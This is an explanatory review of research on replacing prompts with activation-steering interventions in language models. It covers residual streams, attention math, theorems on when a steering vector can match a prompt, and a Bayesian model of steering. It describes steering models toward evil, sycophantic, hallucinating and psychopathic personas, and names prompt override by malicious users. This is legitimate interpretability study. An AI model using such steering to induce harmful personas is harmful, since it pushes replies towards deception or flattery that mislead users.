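# Distilling the effect of a prompt into a simple intervention on a language model's activations

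## Prompts, activations and steering vectors

A language model is a program that continues text, and people usually change how it writes by changing the text it starts from. For example, adding "answer as briefly as you can" before a question makes the reply shorter. Researchers use the term prompt steering for changing a model's behaviour by adding instructions or examples to its input. The instruction leaves the model itself unchanged but alters the numbers the model computes on the way to each word. Anyone who can run the model on their own machine can record those numbers with and without the instruction. They can then train a small operation to make roughly the same change to the numbers, and leave the instruction out. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) built a method on this idea in *Steer Like the LLM*, and much of the interest is in how simple the operation can be while still reproducing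 the prompt's effect.

### What a model computes

The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. In GPT-2-XL, a small model by present standards, each vector has 1,600 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, of which GPT-3 had 96. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

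Each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the token's original vector plus the output of every layer so far. From here on, "activation" means the value of that total for one token at one layer. Elhage and colleagues also point out that whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. Later layers receive only the sum, not its separate parts, so a vector added by an experimenter travels onward just as a layer's own output would.

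Each layer has two parts. One, a small feed-forward network, works on every token separately. The other, attention, is the only place where information passes between tokens. An attention head computes three vectors from each token's activation: a query, a key and a value. To update token $i$, it compares that token's query $q_i$ with the keys of token $i$ and all earlier tokens, turns the comparisons into weights, and takes the weighted average of the values:

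$$y_i=\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{t\le i}\exp(q_i^\top k_t/\sqrt d)}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one. The head then multiplies the average by a matrix and adds the result to token $i$'s residual stream. A layer runs many heads in parallel.

An instruction affects the reply through attention. Its tokens supply extra keys and values, and each token of the reply mixes some of those values into its own activation. More attention weight on the instruction means less on the rest of the text. This weight depends on the query, which differs from token to token, so an instruction need not affect every token of the reply equally.

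A token cannot attend to later tokens, so its keys and values never change as the text grows. The model can therefore compute them once and store them in the key-value cache, which grows in proportion to the input. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model needs 84 gigabytes of memory for one question over a 128,000-token context.

### Steering by adding a vector

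Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs, without changing its weights. *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced activation addition, the simplest version to follow. It requires no training and only two short prompts that differ in the property of interest, such as "Love" and "Hate". The experimenter pads the shorter prompt so that both have the same number of tokens, runs the model on each, records the activations at the entrance to one chosen layer, and subtracts the second set from the first. The difference is the steering vector (strictly, one vector per token of the short prompts). When the model later runs on a user's text, the experimenter multiplies the steering vector by a number, the steering coefficient, and adds the result to the activations at the same layer before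 the remaining layers run as usual.

Given the opening "I hate you because", the unmodified model continued with an insult. With the love-minus-hate vector added, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Turner and colleagues also tested a vector for weddings at different layers of GPT-2-XL. It already had an effect at the first layer and worked best at the sixth, where over 90% of completions contained wedding-related words, against about 2% without it. On a toxicity benchmark, the method lowered the toxicity score of OPT, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, from 0.134 to 0.112, but raised a measure of disfluency from 8.9 to 13.8.

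Most later work writes the operation in a barer form. If $A_i$ is the activation of token $i$ at the chosen layer, the steered activation is

$$A_i' = A_i+\alpha\,z$$

with one steering vector $z$ and one coefficient $\alpha$ for every token steered. This is constant steering.

A vector from a single pair of prompts has an obvious weakness, since "Love" and "Hate" differ in more ways than sentiment and the subtraction keeps all of them. The standard remedy is to average. A researcher collects activations from many texts that show the trait and from many that do not, and takes

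$$z=\operatorname{mean}(A\mid\text{trait})-\operatorname{mean}(A\mid\text{no trait})$$

which goes by the name of difference in means. Accidental differences between individual texts tend to cancel, and what the whole set has in common remains. An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, credit Rimsky and colleagues, in 2024, with averaging over many examples in this way to get a more stable direction. There is still no training in it, only subtraction.

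Constant steering belongs to a wider family, the rank-one interventions. These let the coefficient differ from token to token but keep the direction fixed:

$$A_i' = A_i+\alpha_i\,z$$

The name comes from linear algebra. If the changes $\alpha_i z$ for all tokens are stacked as the rows of a matrix, every row is a multiple of the same vector, so the matrix has rank one. Such an intervention can change the activations of some tokens a lot and leave others unchanged, but all the changes lie along one line. Heyman and Vandeputte's replacement for a prompt has this form at each layer where it acts.

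### Where the prompt's effect can go

Distillation means training one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). The student usually learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry more information than a single sampled token. A common measure of the mismatch between the two models' distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they differ more. To distil a prompt, the same model can serve as both teacher and student, with the prompt included only in the teacher's input. Several otherwise similar methods differ in which part of the student they train.

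The oldest answer is the weights. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced context distillation, which minimises

$$L(\theta)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X\mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

where $C$ is the prompt, $p_0$ the original model and $p_\theta$ the model in training. This is a different thing from training on the prompt's own text, and a toy case from the same work makes the difference plain. Show a model the numbers 1 to 63 and it expects 64 next. Train it on that list, and with an empty input it has no particular expectation of 64; it has learned that such lists exist. Distillation aims at the first kind of effect. In the 2021 experiments it came close to the prompt without quite reaching it: human raters preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time.

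Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, trained the student on its own answers, written without the prompt. At each token, training moves the student's probabilities towards those the prompted teacher would have given, so the student learns from its own mistakes. On medical questions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 68.4% with no system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), 72.2% with one, and 76.7% without one after distillation. The student had also trained on questions from the same dataset, so its gain over the prompted model may not come from the prompt.

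A prompt's effect can also be put into the input as vectors, called soft prompts, that don't correspond to any word. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) trained a few such vectors on labelled tasks, placing them before the input's token vectors and keeping the model frozen. Five of these vectors for an 11-billion-parameter model contain 20,480 numbers. In *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs*, Dong, Jia and colleagues (2025) used the technique for distillation. They trained one vector to replace a system prompt of up to 3,000 tokens, and report that it keeps about 98% of the prompt's performance.

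That percentage can mislead because the unprompted model already scores well above zero. Any replacement for a prompt has to be measured by how much of the prompt's gain over that baseline it keeps. In a role-playing test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model won 60.4% of comparisons with no system prompt, 69.3% with the full prompt and 66.2% with the single vector. The vector therefore kept 95% of the score but only about 65% of the gain. For a Qwen model on the same test, where the prompt added far more, the vector kept 97% of the gain.

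*Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) trained keys and values directly at every layer, rather than only changing the input, so that later tokens attend to them as if some text had come before. The prefix amounted to about 0.1% of the model's parameters. Eyuboglu and colleagues later applied the idea to long documents. They train a small key-value cache, using a context-distillation objective, to replace the much larger one that the full text would produce. On their benchmarks, it matched the performance of the full text with 38.6 times less memory. A follow-up, *Cartridges++* (2026), found that a cache trained on one document disrupts answers to unrelated questions. Its remedy includes a router that turns the cache on or off for each question.

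The remaining option, and the subject of this report, is to store the prompt's effect in an intervention on activations. A soft prompt or trained prefix still occupies positions in front of the text, and these affect the reply only when its tokens attend to them. A steering vector occupies no positions because it is added directly to the residual stream of the existing tokens. A distilled intervention is a small trained operation of this kind that replaces the prompt and imitates either its effect on the activations or the replies it produces.

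### What people hope to gain

The reasons for distilling a prompt into a simple intervention are goals that the intervention may not achieve. Activation steering has often performed worse than the prompts it would replace, and Heyman and Vandeputte set out to close that gap.

One aim is to make the strength of a prompt's effect adjustable. One can adjust a prompt only by rewording it, and a phrase like "be somewhat more formal" gives imprecise control. With a steering vector, one can halve the coefficient, double it or set it to zero, though the behaviour may not change smoothly in response. Known drawbacks of activation steering, according to An and colleagues, include possible damage to fluency or reasoning and the need for someone to pick the layer anew for each architecture.

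Another reason to distill a prompt is that the model no longer has prompt tokens to process or store, and there is no instruction that a malicious user can try to override or that can fade over a long conversation. The savings are largest for long prompts, but the conference summary of *Steer Like the LLM* describes the method as aimed at single instructions, not full system prompts, and not yet a drop-in replacement for prompting. Removing a dozen tokens saves very little, and each new instruction requires its own training, as with context distillation.

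Distilling a prompt appeals to people who study how models work mainly because it produces a small object that might show what the prompt does. The alternatives do this badly. Lester and colleagues could not interpret their soft prompts, beyond noticing that vectors initialized from the names of the answer categories tended to stay near those words. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained a second model to put soft prompts into plain language, and the translations, when used as prompts, kept on average 32% of the original's performance. A steering vector is also a list of numbers, and being small does not make it readable. But a rank-one intervention splits the prompt's effect into a direction and a strength, with one number per token for the strength. A researcher can print these numbers above the words of a reply to see where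 the intervention acts. They can learn about the prompt this way only if the intervention acts where the prompt did.

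## The effect of a prompt, written as a change in activations

An instruction changes the activations of the tokens that come after it, and the most direct way to measure the change is by subtraction. Take a question $x$, say whether traditional holidays have become too commercial, and a steered prompt $x'$, which is the same question with an instruction to flatter the user in front. Heyman and Vandeputte let the model answer $x'$ and keep the response $y'$. They then run the model over that finished response twice, once after $x'$ and once after $x$, and record the activations. For token $i$ of the response at layer $l$, the prompt-induced shift is

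$$\Delta_{l,i}=A_{l,i}(x'y')-A_{l,i}(x\,y')$$

In these two runs, the model only processes existing text and generates none. Tokens are matched by their position in the response, because their position in the full input differs between the runs. The question's tokens also appear in both runs, so they have shifts too if the instruction comes before them.

For any prompt, adding the shift to the unprompted activations gives exactly the prompted activations, by definition. So Heyman and Vandeputte's description of prompting as a form of activation steering is at first only a change of notation. Computing the shift still requires the prompt, the model's weights and the whole response so far. The description becomes informative once someone finds a simpler function that approximates the shift, and how likely that is depends on what the shifts look like.

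### Why the response must stay the same

Suppose the experimenter let the model write one response with the instruction and one without, then subtracted the second response's activations from the first's. The responses would diverge after a few tokens, so the twelfth token might be "love" in one and "shops" in the other. Much of an activation reflects the token it belongs to, so the result would mix the effect of the instruction with the difference between the tokens.

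*Towards Explainability of SLMs by investigating Token Level Activation* (2026) measures how much the activations at layer 8 of a small language model change when "Enjoying a beautiful day at the park!" becomes "Enjoying a beautiful walk at the beach!" The activations at the two replaced nouns changed by 17.8 and 15.8, together nearly half of the total of 73.6 over all tokens. The activation at "Enjoying" changed by 4.2, even though it comes before both nouns. This change would be zero in a left-to-right model, so the model's tokens must also attend to later ones.

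Because the text is held fixed, the shift at a late token measures only what the instruction adds given the earlier words. It leaves out the effect the instruction has by changing those words. In the unprompted run, the model processes a flattering response that it would probably not have generated, and the flattery so far already affects its activations, so subtracting them removes that effect. A difference in means over separate flattering and neutral responses includes both the instruction's added effect and the effect of the changed words.

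### Accumulated and local shift

Two baselines are reasonable to subtract at any layer $l$. The accumulated shift subtracts the activations from a run with no instruction anywhere, as above, so it includes the prompt's full effect from the first layer up to layer $l$.

The local shift isolates the contribution of layer $l$. To compute it, one takes the prompted activations from layer $l-1$, replaces those of the instruction's tokens with the activations of the tokens that take their place in the unprompted run, and runs layer $l$ on the result. (If the instruction was a prefix that nothing replaces, the layer presumably runs without those tokens.) The response tokens still carry everything they picked up from the instruction in earlier layers, but they can't attend to it in layer $l$. Subtracting this output from the layer's ordinary prompted output gives the local shift, which is what the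 layer contributed by letting the response tokens attend to the instruction.

In symbols, let $H'$ and $H$ be the activations of the shared tokens on entering layer $l$, with and without the prompt. Let $C'$ be the activations of the instruction's tokens and $C$ their replacement. If $F_l$ is the output of the layer for the shared tokens, then

$$\Delta^{\text{acc}}_l=F_l(H',C')-F_l(H,C),\qquad \Delta^{\text{loc}}_l=F_l(H',C')-F_l(H',C)$$

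The local shifts do not simply add up to the accumulated one. Write $f_l$ for the part that the layer adds to the residual stream, so that $F_l(H,C)=H+f_l(H,C)$. A little algebra then gives

$$\Delta^{\text{acc}}_l=\Delta^{\text{acc}}_{l-1}+\Delta^{\text{loc}}_l+\big[f_l(H',C)-f_l(H,C)\big]$$

The residual stream carries the first term forward unchanged. The bracketed expression is the layer's response to activations that have already shifted, and it would be present even if the layer could not attend to the instruction. In the first layer, $H$ and $H'$ are identical, so the two shifts are equal. A later layer can have almost no local shift and still increase the accumulated shift.

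A replacement that acts at a single layer has to produce the whole accumulated shift there, while one that acts at every layer only has to produce the local shift at each layer, provided its earlier interventions were accurate.

### Why the shift differs from token to token

The attention formula lets one split a head's output into what comes from the prompt and what comes from the other tokens. For one attention head and one token $i$, let $m_i$ be the share of attention that goes to the prompt, meaning the sum of the weights $a_{ij}$ over the tokens of the steering instruction. Let $p_i$ be the output the head would give if token $i$ could attend only to those tokens, and $o_i$ its output over all the others. The head's actual output is then

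$$y_i=(1-m_i)\,o_i+m_i\,p_i$$

This is exact. The ratio between two attention weights depends only on those two tokens' own scores, so taking the prompt away scales all the remaining weights up by the same factor, $1/(1-m_i)$, and leaves their proportions alone. The output without the prompt is therefore just $o_i$, and the shift in the head's output is

$$y_i-o_i=m_i\,(p_i-o_i)$$

*Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2021) derived the identity for prefix-tuning. An appendix to *Rethinking Efficient Tuning Methods from a Unified Perspective* (2023) gives the same split for prompt tokens.

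For example, suppose a head's output has only two entries, and $o=(1,2)$ and $p=(6,2)$ at both of two tokens. At the first token, the prompt's share is 0.4, so the output is $0.6\,(1,2)+0.4\,(6,2)=(3,2)$, a shift of $(2,0)$. At the second, the prompt's share is 0.02, so the output is $(1.1,2)$, a shift of $(0.1,0)$. A constant steering vector set to the average of the two shifts, $(1.05,0)$, would be about half the correct shift for the first token and more than ten times the correct shift for the second.

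The share depends partly on length. If a token spread its attention evenly, a 12-token instruction would get a share of 0.4 when there were 18 other tokens to attend to, and 0.02 when there were 588. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) notes the same dependence on length in trained prefixes, and its method uses a constant in place of the share. Length alone would make the shift fade steadily along a response, but the share also depends on the token's query. Since the query comes from the token's own activation, it may be possible to predict the strength of the shift from that activation. Heyman and Vandeputte's replacement includes a gate for this reason.

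Since attention weights are always positive, the share of attention that goes to the prompt can get very small but never reaches zero. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that, in a network made of a single standard attention head, no prefix leaves the output unchanged on every input. Even an irrelevant instruction usually has some effect on the activations.

A large share of attention does not guarantee a large effect on behaviour either. In an experiment in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (2026), lengthening a trained prefix from 2 slots to 32 raised its share of attention from 0.191 to 0.296, but accuracy only rose from 0.641 to 0.645. An initialization fault had made all the slots identical, so the longer prefix attracted more attention without containing anything new. The shift also depends on $p_i-o_i$, so a large share changes little if the prompt's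 values resemble what the head would have output without the prompt.

### What the account of a single head leaves out

A layer has many heads, each with its own share and its own $p_i-o_i$. Their contributions add up, so if different heads attend to the instruction at different tokens, both the direction and the strength of the total shift change along the response. Even within one head, $p_i$ and $o_i$ depend on the query, and $o_i$ also depends on the text so far. The feed-forward network then transforms the sum nonlinearly. The identity does not imply that the shifts lie on a single line, and separate theorems address whether a steering vector can match them exactly.

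From the second layer on, the response tokens' queries, keys and values have already shifted, so $o_i$ in the prompted run is no longer what the head would output in an unprompted one. The identity still describes how attention contributes to the local shift, because $o_i$ keeps the shifted activations and removes only the instruction. It does not describe the accumulated shift, because a token may not attend to the instruction at all and still be influenced by it through earlier response tokens that did.

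In an experiment in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025), the simple picture failed by the second layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Math. Inserting meaningless tokens into the input clearly lowered the average attention weight on later tokens in the first layer, as the identity requires. In the second and third layers, the averages with and without the insertion had no systematic relation.

Some models also have an attention sink, which receives a head's attention when little of it is needed elsewhere. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) reports that in gpt-oss, a learned sink receives between 13 and 70 percent of the attention in every layer, and a trained prefix takes part of that in the first layers. The split into two parts still holds if the sink counts as one of the "other tokens". But some of the prompt's share then comes from attention that previously went to the sink, so the text loses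 less attention than $m_i$ suggests.

### Where the shift is large

Heyman and Vandeputte measured both kinds of shift in the instruction-tuned models Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They tested the traits evil, sycophantic and hallucinating, using questions and instructions from Chen and colleagues' 2025 persona-vectors benchmark. They measured the strength of a shift by its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

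The strength varied between tokens in all three models, with large shifts at some and hardly any at others. Constant steering can reproduce the accumulated shift only if the shift has the same direction and length at every token, and the measured lengths differed.

In sycophantic responses from Llama-3.2-3B, Heyman and Vandeputte also found that the large shifts consistently occurred at sentence markers and at what they call branching points, where the response could turn towards the trait or away from it. In one of their examples, the user complains that holidays have become too commercial and asks whether the model agrees. The reply includes the word "wholeheartedly", which the model writes as three tokens. After "whole" and "heart", the rest of the word is nearly determined, so an instruction to flatter can change little. It can change more at the end of a sentence, because the next one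 could bring more praise or a mild objection.

That explanation is plausible, but the attention identity only allows for the pattern and doesn't predict it. The evidence for the pattern is also weaker than the evidence for unevenness in general. It comes from reading highlighted responses, and the two that the paper prints are both sycophantic responses from the smallest model. Readers have to judge for themselves what is a branching point, and the paper gives no count. The length of a shift also doesn't measure how much of it affects the next word.

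In each model, the shifts varied across layers in nearly the same way for all three traits. Both the local and the accumulated shift were larger in later layers in absolute terms. The local shift dipped in the early-to-middle layers of the two Llama models. For Qwen, Heyman and Vandeputte describe an oscillation with a downward trend. This is hard to reconcile with the growth in later layers, unless they mean the shift divided by the length of the activation, which they also plotted.

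Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, found similar growth with depth when they gave three language models and three vision-language models the same texts or images under two prompts, such as "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?". The normalized squared distance between the two sets of activations was between 0.0001 and 0.01 in early layers and rose almost without interruption to between 0.1 and 1 at the top.

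The instruction's effect also alternates between layers, which is visible only in the local shift. In each of Heyman and Vandeputte's three models, the instruction adds almost nothing in some layers, except at the first few tokens of the question. In the layers between these, it affects many tokens, and the most strongly shifted tokens are mostly the same from layer to layer. The first few tokens may be an exception because they have little besides the instruction to attend to.

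The local shift also seems to indicate which layer to steer. Chen and colleagues had chosen their steering layers by testing which worked best. Heyman and Vandeputte report that in 8 of 9 combinations of model and trait, the chosen layer was the last one with a high local shift or the one directly after it. The accumulated shift starts to level off at around the same depth. This makes sense for a replacement that acts at only one layer, because acting earlier would leave out what the instruction still adds at later layers.

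However, the count of 8 out of 9 overstates the evidence. Chen and colleagues never tested Llama-3.2-3B, and Heyman and Vandeputte picked layer 16 for it themselves, so others had chosen the layer in only six of the nine combinations. In Llama-3.1-8B that layer was 16 for every trait, and in Qwen it was 20 for two traits and 16 for the third. Because the profiles are so similar across traits, these six amount to a few observations on two models. If the pattern held more widely, one could choose a steering layer by measuring the prompt's effect instead of trying each layer in turn.

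These measurements all concern the length of the change. Cheng and Kriegeskorte partly answer whether its direction is the same across inputs. They looked for a single operation that would turn the activations under one prompt into those under another, and tested it on texts and images they had not used for fitting. Adding one fixed vector accounted for most of the change they could explain, especially in early layers. Rotating, stretching and mixing the entries explained smaller additional amounts, mainly in middle and late layers. When they inserted the transformed activations into a run with the first prompt, the fixed vector alone moved the answers substantially towards those of the second prompt, and the more flexible operations moved them further. Much of a prompt's effect can therefore be common to many inputs, at least at the last token of the input, the only position they examined.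 They did not measure whether the direction also stays the same over the course of a response.

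## When steering can match a prompt in theory

Cheng and Kriegeskorte measured how much of a prompt's effect one fixed vector can account for. Whether a vector could account for all of it is a mathematical question, and the answer depends on how much of the model one holds fixed. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, hold nearly everything fixed and prove that an exact match exists. They compare changing a single attention head's output by adding a prompt token to the text with changing it by shifting the activation of an existing token.

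### One token doing the work of two

Let $t$ be the last token of the user's text and $p$ a one-token prompt placed after it. A later token attends to both, using the query $q$. Before normalization, its attention weight on any token $j$ is $w_j=\exp(q^\top k_j/\sqrt d)$. The head's output with the prompt is then

$$\frac{S_v+w_t v_t+w_p v_p}{S_w+w_t+w_p}$$

where $S_v$ is the sum of $w_jv_j$ over all the other tokens and $S_w$ the sum of their weights. Steering has to produce the same fraction without $p$. It does so if $t$'s new weight is $w_t+w_p$ and its new value is the weighted average of $v_t$ and $v_p$, because $t$ then adds to the top and bottom exactly what the two tokens added together.

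For example, suppose $t$ has weight 1 and value 2, $p$ has weight 3 and value 10, and the other tokens have a total weight of 4 and values of zero. The output is $(2+30)/8=4$ with the prompt and $2/5=0.4$ without it. If steering gives $t$ a weight of 4 and a value of 8, the output without the prompt is also $32/8=4$.

A single shift has to achieve both changes, because the head computes the key and the value from the same activation. Moving $t$'s activation the fraction $s=w_p/(w_t+w_p)$ of the way towards $p$'s gives the right value (three quarters of the way in the example). This also changes the key, but generally not by the right amount. Zhu and Zhu correct the weight with a second vector $u$. Write $W_K$ and $W_V$ for the matrices that turn an activation into a key and a value. The vector $u$ must satisfy $W_Vu=0$, so that adding it leaves the value alone, and $q^\top W_Ku\neq0$, so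 that it still changes the attention score. The full shift is

$$r=s\,(A_p-A_t)+c\,u$$

where the number $c$ brings $t$'s weight to exactly $w_t+w_p$.

The theorem requires such a $u$ to exist, which is an easy condition to satisfy. In Llama-3.1-8B, an activation has 4,096 entries and a head's value vector has 128, so the value matrix sends at least 3,968 independent directions to zero. The condition fails only if none of these directions affects the attention score. The other assumptions matter more. The query and the original activations of all the context tokens must be the same in both calculations, and the proof leaves out positional encoding and normalization, which real models have.

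### Where the match survives

The shift $r$ depends on the query, and every token of a reply has its own. Zhu and Zhu therefore ask which other queries the same shift would also suit. The match rests on two ratios: the weight of $p$ relative to $t$, and the factor by which steering multiplies $t$'s weight. Both stay the same if the new query $q'$ satisfies

$$(q'-q)^\top(k_p-k_t)=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad(q'-q)^\top W_Kr=0$$

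If queries have 128 entries, the set of queries that meet these conditions has 126 or 127 dimensions. Even so, the queries in an actual reply may fall outside the set, because they would have to keep two attention scores exactly constant.

The prompt's share of attention can still vary within this set, as long as $t$'s original weight varies in proportion. Later tokens pick up the shift through attention, so it can affect some of them strongly and others hardly at all. Adding a constant vector directly to every token of the reply doesn't allow this variation.

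Outside the set, the error has a ceiling that rises in proportion to the query's distance $\rho$ from it:

$$\text{error}\le\frac{V\,(2\lVert k_p-k_t\rVert+\lVert W_Kr\rVert)}{4\sqrt d}\;\rho$$

Here $V$ is the largest distance between any two of the original value vectors, and the error also cannot exceed $V$. The 4 appears because the logistic curve that converts a difference in scores into a share of attention has a slope of at most one quarter. The actual error may be much smaller than the bound.

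A real instruction has more than one token, and most steering methods change more than one activation. Zhu and Zhu prove that a match still exists when the prompt has several tokens and the same shift is applied to several existing ones. The construction is similar. As a group, the steered tokens must end up with the total weight and average value that they and the prompt tokens had together. But the match depends on the relative weights of all these tokens, so each additional token can impose another condition on the query. With a 12-token prompt and one steered token, the set of queries for which the match holds keeps at least 115 of the 128 dimensions. With a 127-token prompt, the guarantee may cover only the original query. Steering more tokens can shrink the set in the same way, so spreading a shift over more of the text doesn't necessarily make the match more robust.

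Zhu and Zhu also calculate how strongly one must steer a single token to match weaker steering at many. The coefficient must be multiplied by the total attention on all the steered tokens divided by the attention on the single token. For example, if two tokens receive a quarter and three quarters of the attention, steering only the first requires a coefficient four times as large. This is exact only if steering leaves the attention weights unchanged. They apply the same idea in behavioural experiments, where steering only the first token or first few often retains much of the control.

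### The test in a real attention layer

To test whether the geometry holds in practice, Zhu and Zhu ran three measurements on OLMo 3 7B with 100 examples. They first counted the dimensions of the matching set and found fewer when the prompt or the steered span was longer. This is weak evidence for the theory, since the count follows from the keys almost by definition.

The second measurement is more informative. They used a four-token prompt, steered one input token and three generated ones, and fitted a shift that approximately matched the prompted attention output for one query. They then disturbed the query, either in random directions or in directions that should worsen the match according to the theory. The error was very small when the disturbed query stayed in the matching set and grew with distance from it. They ran the test in the model's own attention computation, including the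 normalization and positional encoding that the theorems omit.

Finally, the error tended to grow when they lengthened the prompt and steered only the last input token. It also tended to grow when they kept a one-token prompt and steered more tokens, whether in the input alone or in both the input and the reply.

These results support the predicted pattern, but they don't establish how well steering matches a prompt in practice. The second measurement used artificial disturbances, so it doesn't show how far the queries in an ordinary reply lie from the matching set. The error also measures the distance between attention outputs, not how much that distance affects the choice of the next word.

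### When several heads need the same shift

The theorem provides a shift for one head, but a layer has many heads that all receive the same shifted activation. Zhu and Zhu construct a small example with two heads in which each head has a shift that matches its prompted output, but no single shift works for both. Activations have two entries, $x$ and $y$. One head uses $x$ as the value and $y$ as the key, and the other does the reverse. With the prompt, both heads output about $-0.42$. Reproducing this output in the first head requires a more negative $x$, but that makes the second head attend less to the token. By symmetry, a shift that works for both would need $x=y$, but the outputs then stay above $-0.37$.

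An exact match for the whole layer may still exist in other cases. The layer multiplies the heads' outputs by a matrix and adds them up, so errors in different heads can cancel. But the single-head theorem doesn't guarantee a match.

For OLMo 3 7B, Zhu and Zhu solved numerically for a shift across all heads that would match the effect of a safety instruction at the first generated token. They compared it with the difference-in-means vector for safety and found a positive cosine similarity at the layers they evaluated. They call the directions "highly correlated" in the main text but describe "partial directional alignment" in the appendix. The appendix's wording fits the evidence better, because a positive cosine similarity alone shows only that the directions partly align. The comparison still suggests that the constructed shift, which is specific to one prompt and one input, has something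 in common with a vector averaged over many examples.

### A prompt as a change to the weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, ask how the model's weights would have to change for it to give the prompted output without the prompt. They begin with one layer, in which attention feeds into the feed-forward network, and leave out the residual stream. Let $g'$ be the attention output at some token with the prompt and $g$ the output without it. The feed-forward network starts by multiplying its input by a matrix $W$. Now add to $W$ the matrix

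$$\Delta W=\frac{W(g'-g)\,g^\top}{\lVert g\rVert^2}$$

When $\Delta W$ multiplies $g$, the factor $g^\top g$ cancels the denominator and leaves $W(g'-g)$. So $(W+\Delta W)g=Wg'$, and the rest of the network computes what it would have computed with the prompt. The matrix $\Delta W$ is a column times a row, so it has rank one. Dherin and colleagues prove that it has the smallest sum of squared entries of any matrix with this effect.

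The proof assumes only that $g$ is nonzero. It uses no property of attention or training, so it also applies to recurrent networks, untrained models and any prompt. The equivalence is algebraic, like the definition of the prompt-induced shift, and computing $\Delta W$ requires running the model with the prompt.

With a residual stream, changing $W$ isn't enough, because the attention output also bypasses the feed-forward network. Dherin and colleagues add the missing difference $g'-g$ to the layer's output as a bias. This bias amounts to a steering vector and corresponds to the part of the local shift that comes directly from attention. Making both changes at every layer extends the match through the whole stack. They checked this in a 10-layer transformer trained to solve linear regression problems, and the layer outputs with the context differed by only about $10^{-6}$ from those with the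 two changes in its place.

A rank-one intervention has one direction for all tokens, whereas Dherin and colleagues' result gives each token its own rank-one $\Delta W$, with its own column and row. A rank-one matrix can turn any single nonzero vector into any other, so the theorem doesn't imply that the shifts at different tokens share a direction. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) makes the token's position explicit in the formula and also obtains a rank-one update, but its result still covers only one position at a time.

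There is one case where a fixed direction does work. Linear attention is a simplified form without the exponential and the normalization. For this form, Dherin and colleagues show that the prompt adds

$$\sum_{j\in\text{prompt}}(k_j^\top q)\,v_j$$

to the attention output. If the prompt is a single token, this is one fixed vector, $v_p$, multiplied by a strength that depends on the current token's query. It is exactly a steering vector with a gate. Each further prompt token can add another direction. Ordinary attention spoils the result even for one prompt token, because what the prompt displaces varies along the reply.

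Dherin and colleagues conclude that a single fixed weight update probably can't represent a context exactly in general, so they looked for an approximate one. For a given context, they computed the exact updates for between 1 and 100 queries and fitted a single matrix to them by least squares. Fitting more queries brought the model's output closer to its output with the context, including on 100 new queries. This resembles distilling a prompt into a small fixed change, but the model had only one layer, so errors could not grow through later layers, and it solved linear regression rather than generating text.

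### A prompt as evidence for a concept

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) look for steering that matches a prompt's effect on behaviour, not on individual layers. Each prompt contains up to 128 example exchanges in which the assistant answers questions as, for instance, a psychopath would. They treat the language model as choosing between two concepts, the persona and its absence. The model's "belief" in the persona is a probability $P$, and they assume the model gives the persona's answer with that probability.

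Each example is evidence for the persona, and an ideal reasoner would add the same amount to the persona's log-odds, $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$, for each one. Earlier work found that language models learn from examples more slowly, following a power law, so Bigelow and colleagues have the total evidence from $n$ examples grow as $n^\beta$, with $\beta$ below one.

For steering, they assume that the model represents the persona as a direction in activation space and that a simple logistic classifier can read it off. Adding $\alpha$ times that direction then changes the log-odds by an amount proportional to $\alpha$, whatever the input. In Bayesian terms, it changes the prior probability of the persona before any evidence comes in. The two effects add up:

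$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=b+a\,\alpha+\gamma\,n^{\beta}$$

The constants $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ must be estimated from the model's answers. The formula implies that steering can replace examples. With the made-up values $b=-4$, $a=2$, $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, an unsteered model needs 16 examples before the persona's answer becomes as likely as not. It needs 4 with a steering coefficient of 1, and none with a coefficient of 2. Near this threshold, a small change in the number of examples or the coefficient can noticeably change the answers.

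Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism, each with 1,000 Yes-or-No questions. They steered with a difference-in-means vector, estimated the constants from average answers, and predicted the answers at held-out steering strengths. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predicted and observed probabilities was 0.98. The formula also predicted how many examples the model would need to reach the threshold, with a correlation of 0.97. The correlation for probabilities was similar in three other models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. It was lower, at 0.87, for harmless traits that the models already tended to show, such as an interest in science.

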